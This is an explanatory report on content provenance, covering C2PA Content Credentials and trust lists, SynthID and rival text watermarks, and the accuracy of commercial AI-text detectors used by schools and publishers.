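| Nobody altered it after signing, but the signer is not on the list | Valid | The file matches the signature, but the signer could be anyone |
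| A website compressed it again after signing | Invalid | The file has changed, perhaps innocently |
| A platform removed the credential | No Content Credentials found | Nothing about where the picture came from |

A forger can get a "Valid" result by setting up a certificate authority at home and signing a fake with it, so the word may falsely reassure someone who doesn't know the definitions. The last row is just as easy to misread, because a real photograph that lost its credential on a social network gives the same result as an AI image that never had one. C2PA's remedy combines the credential with a watermark or a fingerprint, a number calculated from the picture's visible content, so that software can find a stored copy of the lost record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the same reason for adding Google's SynthID watermark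 to the company's images: resizing or a screenshot can destroy the signed data.

### From an interim list to a conformance programme

In its early years C2PA relied on an interim trust list, which determined whose certificates its public checking site, Verify, recognised. To join, an organisation filled in a form with its name, a description of its application and details of its certificate, according to Kaye and Dixon. C2PA did not publish the criteria for acceptance.

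C2PA launched a conformance programme and an official list of trusted signers on 4 June 2025, and froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Companies can use their old certificates until they expire, and pictures signed while those certificates were valid still count as valid under the old rules. Checking software may keep using the interim list as long as it shows users which list a signer is on. After the freeze, the Content Authenticity Initiative still described Verify as using the interim list.

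The official trust list contains certificate authorities, and a separate public list contains the products that C2PA has approved. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL, an authority on the trust list may issue full certificates only to products on the other list. A camera maker therefore needs C2PA's approval before it can buy a full certificate. This leaves the authorities less room to compete by being lenient about which products they accept.

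The C2PA conformance programme covers products that attach credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities. Companies can apply without being C2PA members. Applicants sign a legal agreement and supply diagrams and documents, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* sets out. The maker of a signing product must describe how it creates and stores keys and guards against misuse. A checking product must give correct results.

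The certificate records which of two security levels applies. A particular device may get a lower level than its model could reach. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

It is less clear how much C2PA itself verifies. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a talk that Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design the programme, gave just before its launch. Perry said that companies would at first simply assert that they met the requirements, because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Independent checks were to come later. By July 2026 C2PA was telling buyers that a listing gave them an "independent signal". Programme staff review the evidence and ask questions, so the listing is more than a supplier's declaration, but a company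 that passed in the first phase may never have had an outside laboratory examine its product.

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warned buyers that there was a queue. An average of about five products a month passed in the first 11 months. At that pace, approving one product from each of the interested companies would take about two years, although C2PA expects the numbers to rise sharply.

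C2PA lists certificate authorities by name in an online directory, but its guidance does not give a matching count of them. The market for certificates is young. In *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), SSL announced that it was the first publicly trusted authority to offer them for full commercial use, eight months after the programme began.

### Who decides and who pays

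C2PA's Steering Committee has the final say over the programme, which the Conformance Task Force runs. The task force's co-chairs at launch included employees of Google and the chip designer Arm. Kaye and Dixon report that a seat on the Steering Committee costs $27,000 and that only its members may approve final specifications. OpenAI, Meta and Sony have seats, and TikTok joined them in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

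Companies that want their own products listed therefore help decide what a listing requires. OSHA, by contrast, doesn't sell the electrical equipment that its approved laboratories certify. One advantage of industry control is that the companies that write the rules also have to build the format into cameras and apps. But they can also set requirements that suit their own products better than a newcomer's. C2PA's agreements with applicants do provide for mediation and dispute resolution.

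Using the format is free. A company that wants the "trusted" result pays a certificate authority, which sets its own price and may charge more for the higher security level. Perry said that C2PA also planned to introduce fees for the programme. This is an issuer-pays arrangement, but the authority can sell its approval only for products that C2PA has already accepted.

### The news publishers' list

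A viewer of the flood picture may care less about the editing software than about whether the BBC really published it. C2PA's trust list can't be used to confirm that, because C2PA removed the identity of people and organisations from its core specification in January 2024. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, keeps a list that can be used to confirm the publisher.

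IPTC built the list with Project Origin, an earlier provenance effort that helped found C2PA. The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada took part in the trial. The first phase began in 2024 with Truepic as the certificate authority. IPTC later added GlobalSign and now accepts any suitable organisational certificate that fits the C2PA format. The list now also includes the German broadcasters WDR and DW, the news agencies AFP and NTB, France Télévisions and Ireland's RTÉ.

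IPTC confirms that a publisher is the organisation it says it is, but does not judge the publisher's editorial position. If DW had signed the SalamPix pictures it used, its signature would have correctly shown that DW published them, but not how SalamPix made them.

The same file can pass on one list and fail on the other, because C2PA approves products and IPTC approves publishers. IPTC's demonstration tool checks each picture against both IPTC's list and the Content Authenticity Initiative's. Developers of other checking software have to choose which lists to use, and IPTC says it will have to work with them to get its list widely accepted. A publisher gains little from being on IPTC's list if the app where people see its pictures doesn't use that list.

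### Expelling a bad signer

Websites have used a similar system for decades. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that a trusted authority issued the site's certificate. Many organisations issue these certificates, including the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, which charges nothing. They all follow common rules, which issuers and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum. But Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities their own software will accept, and each can remove one.

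In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for google.com, to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. The break-in became public at the end of August. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September.

Symantec was harder to expel because it was one of the largest issuers, and a sudden ban would have cut off many websites. In March 2017 Google's Chrome team accused it of failing to supervise partners that issued certificates on its behalf. Google then withdrew trust in stages, ending with a Chrome release in October 2018, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Unlike the bond investors who were tied to recognised rating agencies, Symantec's customers could switch to another issuer, and browser makers did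 not need Symantec in particular.

C2PA's format had a comparable test in 2025, after Nikon released an update on 27 August that let its Z6III camera sign pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts that Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon discovered that the multiple-exposure mode would sign pictures the camera had not taken. He first got the Z6III to sign a picture from a camera that had no signing feature. He then generated an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got the Z6III to sign an exact copy.

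Horshack got the camera to sign an image it hadn't taken, without breaking any cryptography. The hash, the signature and the certificate all worked as intended. C2PA's FAQs, however, say that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature. But cameras could still sign new pictures if their owners did not reconnect them to the service. The checking tools then available also still accepted the picture of the pug, because they checked for revoked certificates only if the user turned that option on. When Horshack turned it on, the pictures failed. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could and asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

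Time-stamps let software accept a signature made before a certificate expired or was revoked. This is sensible if a key was stolen after the picture was signed. But Nikon's fault existed from the day the service began, so even its earliest pictures were suspect. Software that checked only that a picture was time-stamped before the revocation would have kept accepting them.

A browser maker can protect most of its users with one update. With Content Credentials, every website and app that checks pictures has to use the current list and look for revoked certificates, and nobody can make all of them do it. C2PA could also remove a certificate authority from its list, but this would affect every product that uses the authority, including those that did nothing wrong. The larger the authority, the harder it would be to remove, as Google found with Symantec.

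### Cameras, AI companies and Apple

Camera makers started with news organisations. Sony said in 2024 that it would offer signing on a flagship camera only to selected media outlets, which would need an extra licence. By December 2026 it also offered a service to individual photographers, but only for still pictures. In May 2026, Canon (2026) began offering a system for two of its professional cameras to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues the certificates, adds the time-stamps and checks the pictures afterwards.

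The Pixel 10 brought the format to many more people. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the phone put credentials "into the hands of millions". It also mentions Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera that signs its footage.

Among AI developers, OpenAI has attached credentials to generated images since 2024 and became a conforming company in May 2026. It also released a public tool that checks images for its credentials and watermarks. If the tool finds neither, it gives no result on whether OpenAI's models made the image. The EU's rule on signed metadata gives AI companies another reason to adopt a format that other software can read.

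Apple is the largest company absent from C2PA, which Perry described in May 2025 as "all of the major tech companies except Apple". *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (gen-ai.news, October 2026), a summary of a PetaPixel article, described Apple as engaging with efforts to authenticate content, but still treated signing in the iPhone's own camera as something the company might do in future. Phones matter more than professional cameras because far more people take pictures with them. As long as most genuine phone pictures have no credential, viewers have little reason to suspect a picture that lacks one.

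Governments have begun to use the format for their own material. The US Defense Department displays credentials on its public media site, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on some UK government content in October 2026.

### Whether anyone sees the result

Social networks largely decide whether people see a credential, and they label AI content inconsistently. Indicator, a publication about online deception, has tested five of them twice. For the first audit, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

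In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether an item was labelled depended on the AI tool, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

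Some of the failures began before the upload. Indicator found that Meta, a member of C2PA's Steering Committee, did not seem to attach credentials to content from its meta.ai site. But IPTC noted in its account of the audit that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, which suggests that platforms can label AI content when the generator marks its output reliably.

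The audits cover all kinds of labels, so they don't measure how well Content Credentials work alone. A platform may also label a post because it recognises a watermark or because the person posting declares the use of AI. TikTok's total of more than 3 billion labelled items combines credentials, watermarks and labels that creators add themselves. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the signed data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

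Credentials are very rare on news websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, which tracks pictures from a regular crawl of websites, found them in 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and the rest were on seven news sites. Thirteen passed their checks, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the pictures, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. IPTC can't tell from the crawl how many pictures lost their credentials during editing or publication, but it is clearly still very unusual for a picture to get from a signing camera to a reader's screen as the flood photograph did.

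### Privacy and missing credentials

Kaye and Dixon worry about what credentials reveal. A signed picture can contain the exact place and time it was taken, the camera model and a detailed editing history, and every company that handles the file can read this data automatically, even if viewers never see it. C2PA lets people delete some assertions but not the record of actions, and the credential still shows that someone deleted something. If an earlier version is still stored online, someone may be able to use a watermark or fingerprint to recover the deleted details.

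Putting people's names in credentials creates a greater danger. After C2PA removed identity from the core specification, a separate group, now chaired by an Adobe employee, developed an extension that can link a file to a social media account or a government identity document. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that governments could use such certificates to persecute journalists.

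C2PA answers that the core format doesn't identify people or organisations, and that extensions are for communities that understand the risks. In its guidance, it also tells product makers to get a creator's clear consent before collecting any data. These are sensible protections, but a company can use the format without joining the conformance programme. C2PA therefore can't make every product follow them, and someone filming a protest has to trust the app's maker as well as the specification.

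Kaye and Dixon also object that C2PA had not explained who got onto the trust list or who decided. They finished their research as the conformance programme was starting and did not review it. C2PA has since published its certificate policy and security requirements, and says any certificate authority that meets them can join. This largely answers the complaint about secret criteria. But the industry still approves itself, and an individual photographer can get the "trusted" result only by using an approved company's product.

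The hardest objection to answer is Kaye and Dixon's warning that software and viewers may come to distrust pictures from people who have no credentials, whether those people own an older camera or left the feature off for their own safety. C2PA says its format is voluntary, but its 2026 guidance advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". In IPTC's crawl, that advice would have applied to 6,832 of the 6,845 pictures.

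## Invisible watermarks: SynthID and its rivals

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or text itself, so it can survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information than a Content Credential. It usually shows only that a particular company's AI made or altered the item. Several companies now share Google's SynthID watermark for pictures and audio, and anyone can check for it. For text, each company has its own secret key, and the public can't check for most of the marks.

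### Marking a picture

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel, so a picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high has 786,432 of them. SynthID changes these numbers too slightly for viewers to notice, but in a pattern that software can recognise. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, it uses two neural networks. An encoder adds the pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder examines a picture and produces a score for whether the pattern is there. The decoder can also read a hidden message of up to 136 bits, which identifies the company or product that applied the mark.

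To decide how high a score counts as a watermark, Google runs the decoder on pictures it knows to be marked or unmarked. For example, it can choose a cut-off that only 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures exceed, which keeps the false positive rate at 0.1%. At that rate DW would get about 140 false alarms a day from its agency pictures, far fewer than the 20,000 or so that human checkers might raise. But the decoder would catch only pictures from companies that use SynthID.

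Google's researchers tested SynthID's image watermark against 30 kinds of change, such as compression, cropping and added noise. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks under the harshest versions of these changes, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. When the researchers combined several changes at full strength, it found 98.06% and the best rival found 55.96%. Google ran this comparison itself. Google leaves some images unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, because the pattern would be visible.

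The encoder works on finished pictures from any model, so Google can use one encoder for all its image generators, and other companies can use it without changing their own models.

### Marking a text

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and software then picks one using a random number. A text watermark makes that choice depend on a secret key.

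*Keyrings and TextOrca*, a research post from the French AI company Mistral, describes an early method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then makes the favoured ones somewhat more likely. The division changes at every step, so "grey" might be favoured after "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" in another sentence. Readers see nothing odd, but software with the key can recreate every division and count how many favoured tokens the passage contains.

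Some tokens will be favoured by chance in any text. If the favoured group is a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked passage of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The test compares this with the number actually found, g:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator of z is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. So z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2, which an unmarked passage would reach less than once in 50,000 times.

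Detection depends heavily on the length of the passage. If 65% of the tokens are again favoured but the passage has only 100 tokens, z falls to 3.0, and with 40 tokens it falls to 1.9. A false positive rate of 1% requires a z of about 2.3, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 3.1. The detector would therefore miss the 40-token passage at both rates and the 100-token passage at the 0.1% rate.

Making some words more likely can lower the quality of the writing, so the large AI companies use methods that leave the probabilities unchanged on average. Li Xiang, lead author on OpenAI's method, gave an example in the Chinese news article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose a model would describe the weather as "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally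 likely, but a company uses one key, which leaves a pattern it can test for.

Google's SynthID-Text shares little with the image version except the name. The model draws several candidate tokens, which compete in a kind of tournament. Scores based on the key decide the winner of each round, and the software writes the final winner. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or down.

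No method can mark a word when the model has no real choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where any token but "4" would be a mistake. Mathematics, code and statements of fact therefore carry weaker marks than an essay of the same length.

### Why outsiders can't check

Content Credentials use separate keys for signing and checking, but an ordinary text watermark uses one secret key for both. Without the key, a checker can't tell the favoured tokens from any others. Anyone who has the key can also add the mark to text the company's model never wrote. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a public-key alternative, calls the secret-key approach "simple and powerful" but notes that it centralises checking.

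A company can keep its detector on its own servers and let people submit text to it without giving them the key. A forger can still learn from the detector's answers. Google also keeps its picture decoder on its own servers, so anyone checking a picture has to send it to Google or to a partner with a detector.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, describe current detection as "closed and fragmented" and question whether so much secrecy is necessary. They propose marking text with two keys and publishing one, so that anyone could run a weaker test and any website could build it into its software. If a forger used the public key to fake a mark, the public signal would be suspiciously strong compared with the private one, and the company could spot the difference. In their experiments, a public detector made forgery easier,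 but the private key exposed most of the forgeries.

### How SynthID spread

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023 for a limited group of cloud customers. In May 2025 it opened a checking website, SynthID Detector, with a waiting list that gave priority to journalists and researchers. Google had marked more than 10 billion items by then, and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later, according to PPC Land. People had also used the Gemini app 50 million times to check for marks.

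OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 and to its audio on 31 July. The chip designer Nvidia uses it on output from its Cosmos models, which generate simulated scenes. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also named Apple, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as partners.

Google opened the detector to the public worldwide on 7 October 2026. It checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple's are to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google deletes the uploaded files but keeps a signature of each for 24 hours, and it bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A picture editor can therefore check one suspicious photograph but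 not a whole day's delivery. Google has a separate service for automated checks, which it was previewing in May with chosen partners such as Shutterstock, Snap and Canva (InfoQ, 2026, *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API*).

SynthID is still far from universal. In August 2026 Indicator looked at 13 companies whose tools generate pictures, video or audio, including Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors correctly identified everything in the test.

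### Why OpenAI adopted a rival's mark

OpenAI chose SynthID over a watermark of its own, though it had used its own for audio in an earlier product, Voice Engine. It cited SynthID's durability and its use across platforms, which is a network effect. Only OpenAI's own tool would have read a private mark, whereas Google has been building SynthID checks into Gemini, Search and Chrome.

OpenAI probably loses few customers by sharing the mark, since people rarely choose an image generator for its watermark. Regulation gives both companies another reason to cooperate. Signatories to an EU code of practice have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection work across companies, and Google has cited its SynthID partnerships as its way of doing so.

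According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the company's checking tool reads only OpenAI's marks. It would return "not_detected" for a picture made with Google's tools, although Google's detector may recognise it. Someone who doesn't know where a picture came from would do better to start with Google's detector.

Google gains considerable control because it chooses which companies may use the encoder, sets the cut-off in its own detector and decides who may run automated checks. If it refused a partnership to a small image generator, the tools most people have would not recognise that company's pictures. Google controls the written standard, the approval of issuers and the main place where people see the result, and it also competes with the issuers. Even C2PA divides control of the standard and the approval of issuers among a committee of companies.

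A serious fault in the mark would affect every partner at once. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't freely change the pattern, because the decoder has to recognise pictures that people have already shared. SynthID's partners have no second supplier of the same mark, whereas websites could buy certificates from someone else when browser makers expelled DigiNotar. OpenAI's images, at least, also carry Content Credentials.

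Google lets people use the portal for free, so it pays for their checks. OpenAI mentioned no licence fee in its announcement of the partnership.

### A separate key for every company's text

Text watermarks spread quickly in 2026 because the EU began to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would mark their text, and would do so worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google has released as free software. But Anthropic has its own key, so neither company's detector can recognise text marked by the other's models. By December Anthropic's list of marked models included several older ones, though some of these may stop marking their text if a developer changes certain settings.

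OpenAI uses SynthID for images but not for text. On 5 October it introduced its own text watermark, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex were to mark text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers using certain models through OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

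textGrain deals with a drawback of some earlier methods. If the key decides every word, detection is easiest, but a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. textGrain therefore limits how much of the model's randomness the key may remove. That limit is a matter of taste as well as engineering, and companies may reasonably set it differently.

Meta released an improved version of its TextSeal method in October, and Mistral followed with Keyrings on 2 December. Each company's tests favour its own method. OpenAI found that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's new method detected 91% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, against 89% for both SynthID-Text and textGrain, but these differences are within the margin of error. Mistral reports that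 Keyrings detected 91–95% of 256-token texts at the same false positive rate, more than any of the other three methods.

Meta found larger gaps between the watermarking methods when it used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Meta's new method detected 89% of the answers, textGrain 67% and SynthID-Text 50%. With OpenAI's own version of speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84%, but the large model accepted fewer of the drafted tokens, which slows generation.

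This helps explain why text has no shared watermark like the one for pictures. A company can run a finished picture through Google's encoder, but it has to build a text watermark into the software that chooses each token, where a delay of a few thousandths of a second per token adds up. Releasing the code of SynthID-Text let others copy the method but did not give them a shared key or detector.

The table shows who could use the companies' detectors in late 2026.

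| Detector | What it reads | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Pictures, video and audio from Google and three partners | Anyone, but no bulk queries |
| OpenAI's public tool | OpenAI's pictures and audio | Anyone |
| OpenAI's textGrain detector | Text from OpenAI's models, if marked | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Anthropic's file checker | Content Credentials in files from Claude | Anyone |
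| Anthropic's text detector | Text from Claude, if marked | Eligible organisations and some business customers |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among those who may apply for access. A university may therefore get access, but a student it accuses of using Claude probably can't run the same test.

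*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to many of these watermarking methods, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

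### How well the text marks work

OpenAI tested textGrain with a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology (roughly 150 words each) and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

A positive result is more reliable when marked text is more common. Suppose an organisation checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 1,000 of them carry the mark. The detector finds about 800 and wrongly flags about 90 of the other 9,000, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If only 100 passages carry the mark, it finds 80 and wrongly flags 99, so most of its positive results are wrong. This is a good reason for OpenAI to be cautious about a public text detector. When OpenAI restricted access, it cited both missed marks and false positives.

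Meta's 89% detection rate for textGrain is higher than OpenAI's 80%, even though Meta allowed only a tenth as many false positives. But Meta tested a different model on answers to open-ended questions, and a model leaves a stronger mark when it has more freedom in its choice of words. Detection rates for different kinds of text are therefore a poor guide to which method is better. Anthropic's explanation of its own mark contains no detection rates.

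Editing weakens all these marks. In another of OpenAI's tests, the detector found 92% of marked 400-token passages before editing, 66% after someone changed 10% of the words and 17% after they changed 25%. Detection falls so steeply because the choice of each token depends on the tokens before it. If the method uses the three preceding tokens and a quarter of all tokens change at random, only about 32% (0.75⁴) are unchanged and still follow the same three tokens. In the simple test above, the z-score of a 400-token passage with 65% favoured tokens would fall from 6.0 to about 1.9, below the 1% cut-off.

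Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that OpenAI's textGrain copes less well with heavy editing than some older methods. Their result concerns very long texts, but a rough example that ignores constant factors illustrates the difference. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's first choice always has a probability of 90%, textGrain becomes undetectable when fewer than about 10% of the tokens keep the mark, while a method in which the key settles every choice is detectable down to about 3%. They trace the weakness to a detail of textGrain's design, not to the limit on lost randomness, so OpenAI may be able to reduce the weakness.

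Even a correct positive result doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. If a novelist asks Claude to translate a chapter, Claude chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. Light proofreading usually changes too few words to trigger the detector, but Anthropic warns that it sometimes can, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

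### Unmarked models and missing marks

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The text watermark is in the software that picks the tokens, not in the model, so whoever runs the model decides whether to watermark its output, and the company that released it can't make them.

Even if everyone who hosts such a model marked its output, checking would be difficult. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key. A reader who wanted to know whether the model wrote a post would have to try 100 detectors. False positives would also add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 flags a given human-written text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five detectors it is about 5%.

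A study from the European Commission (2026) assessed text marks partly on interoperability, which it defined as how feasible it is to use one detection approach for all providers and technologies. If many companies published half-keys of the kind Milis and colleagues propose, one website could run all their tests together. Running many tests would still require a stricter cut-off to keep false positives down, so the website would miss more marked text.

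A missing watermark does not show who wrote a text or made a picture. The item may be human work, may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, may have lost its mark through editing, or may be too short to test. If a teacher got access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's text detectors and found no mark in a student's essay, the teacher still could not rule out either company's models.

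## AI-text detectors sold to schools and publishers

A teacher who finds no watermark in an essay can still run it through a detector that analyzes the wording. These detectors work without help from AI companies, so one product can cover text from every model. The best ones now very rarely mistake human writing for AI text. They miss much more AI text when someone has disguised it or told the model to imitate a particular writer. The main independent tests do not include Turnitin, which has the strongest position in universities.

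### How the detectors work

The older method measures how predictable a text is. Software runs the text through a language model and records the probability that the model gives to each word. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the usual measure is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 5, the text's perplexity is 5, and if it gives every word 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so detectors that measure perplexity treat a low value as a sign of AI. Some also measure burstiness, which is how much predictability varies within the text, because people's writing tends to vary more than chatbots' does.

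But plain human writing is predictable too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Four simple predictability measures each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts as AI-written. Binoculars, which compares probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none.

Many commercial detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples of human and AI writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how the company Pangram pairs human texts with AI texts that closely match them. For a 200-word human review of a pizza restaurant, for example, the AI text might be a 200-word review of the same restaurant. The classifier has to learn from the style because the subject and length are the same. Pangram also looks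 for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI and retrains it on them. According to the research group Epoch AI, the company reports that this pushes its false positive rate towards zero.

GPTZero began in 2023 by measuring perplexity and burstiness. Epoch AI still describes it that way, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes it as a classifier that the company trained on human text and the output of several models.

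*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector offers only a label and a score. An accused student therefore has no evidence to examine, whereas a plagiarism checker can show a teacher the source that a student copied.

### Who buys them

Turnitin sells plagiarism and AI checks to schools and universities, usually through institution-wide contracts. GPTZero sells to teachers and students as well as institutions. Copyleaks serves schools and businesses, while Originality.ai sells mainly to web publishers and marketers. Pangram's *AI Detector* page lists Substack, Quora and the news-rating company NewsGuard as customers, and individuals can try the product free.

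Schools and publishers usually pay for AI-text detectors, whereas bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, so a detector vendor has little reason to favor the writer. But if the detector wrongly flags a student's work as AI-written, the student faces the accusation.

### How accurate they are

Two studies have compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai directly. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including reviews, news stories, novels and CVs. Four AI models each wrote a matching version of every passage.

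Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 human authors. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 594 passages. Half came from simple requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For the other half, the model read five passages by a real author and then imitated that author's style.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
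| Human passages wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| AI passages missed, by model (Jabarian and Imas) | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Human passages wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, simple request (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Jabarian and Imas's figures use a cut-off of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1. At that cut-off, GPTZero missed fewer AI-written passages than Pangram did for three of the four models. But a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different detectors' scales, so Jabarian and Imas suggest that buyers first decide how many false positives they will accept, then adjust each detector to that limit and compare the misses. They found that only Pangram could meet a false-positive limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

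GPTZero replied that the researchers had read the wrong field in its software's output. The complaint is plausible, because GPTZero's false positive rate in the original study stayed the same as the cut-off moved from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that the field held little more than a yes or no. In GPTZero's own rerun, its detector came first, catching 99.3% of AI texts with a false positive rate of about 0.1%, though a vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion.

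A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human passages could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a larger check, in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* had published before ChatGPT was released.

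The same study also found that Pangram can miss most of the text a model rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite human-written abstracts, and sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each version. It missed 6.5% of those from GPT-5 but 79.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers also trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 newer versions, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer. A detector can therefore work well for months and then fail on text from a new model. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that the researchers tested.

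The next version, Pangram 4.1, now has competition from general-purpose AI models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested these models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price. One of the study's authors works at Pangram, which makes the results more convincing because they favour its rivals.

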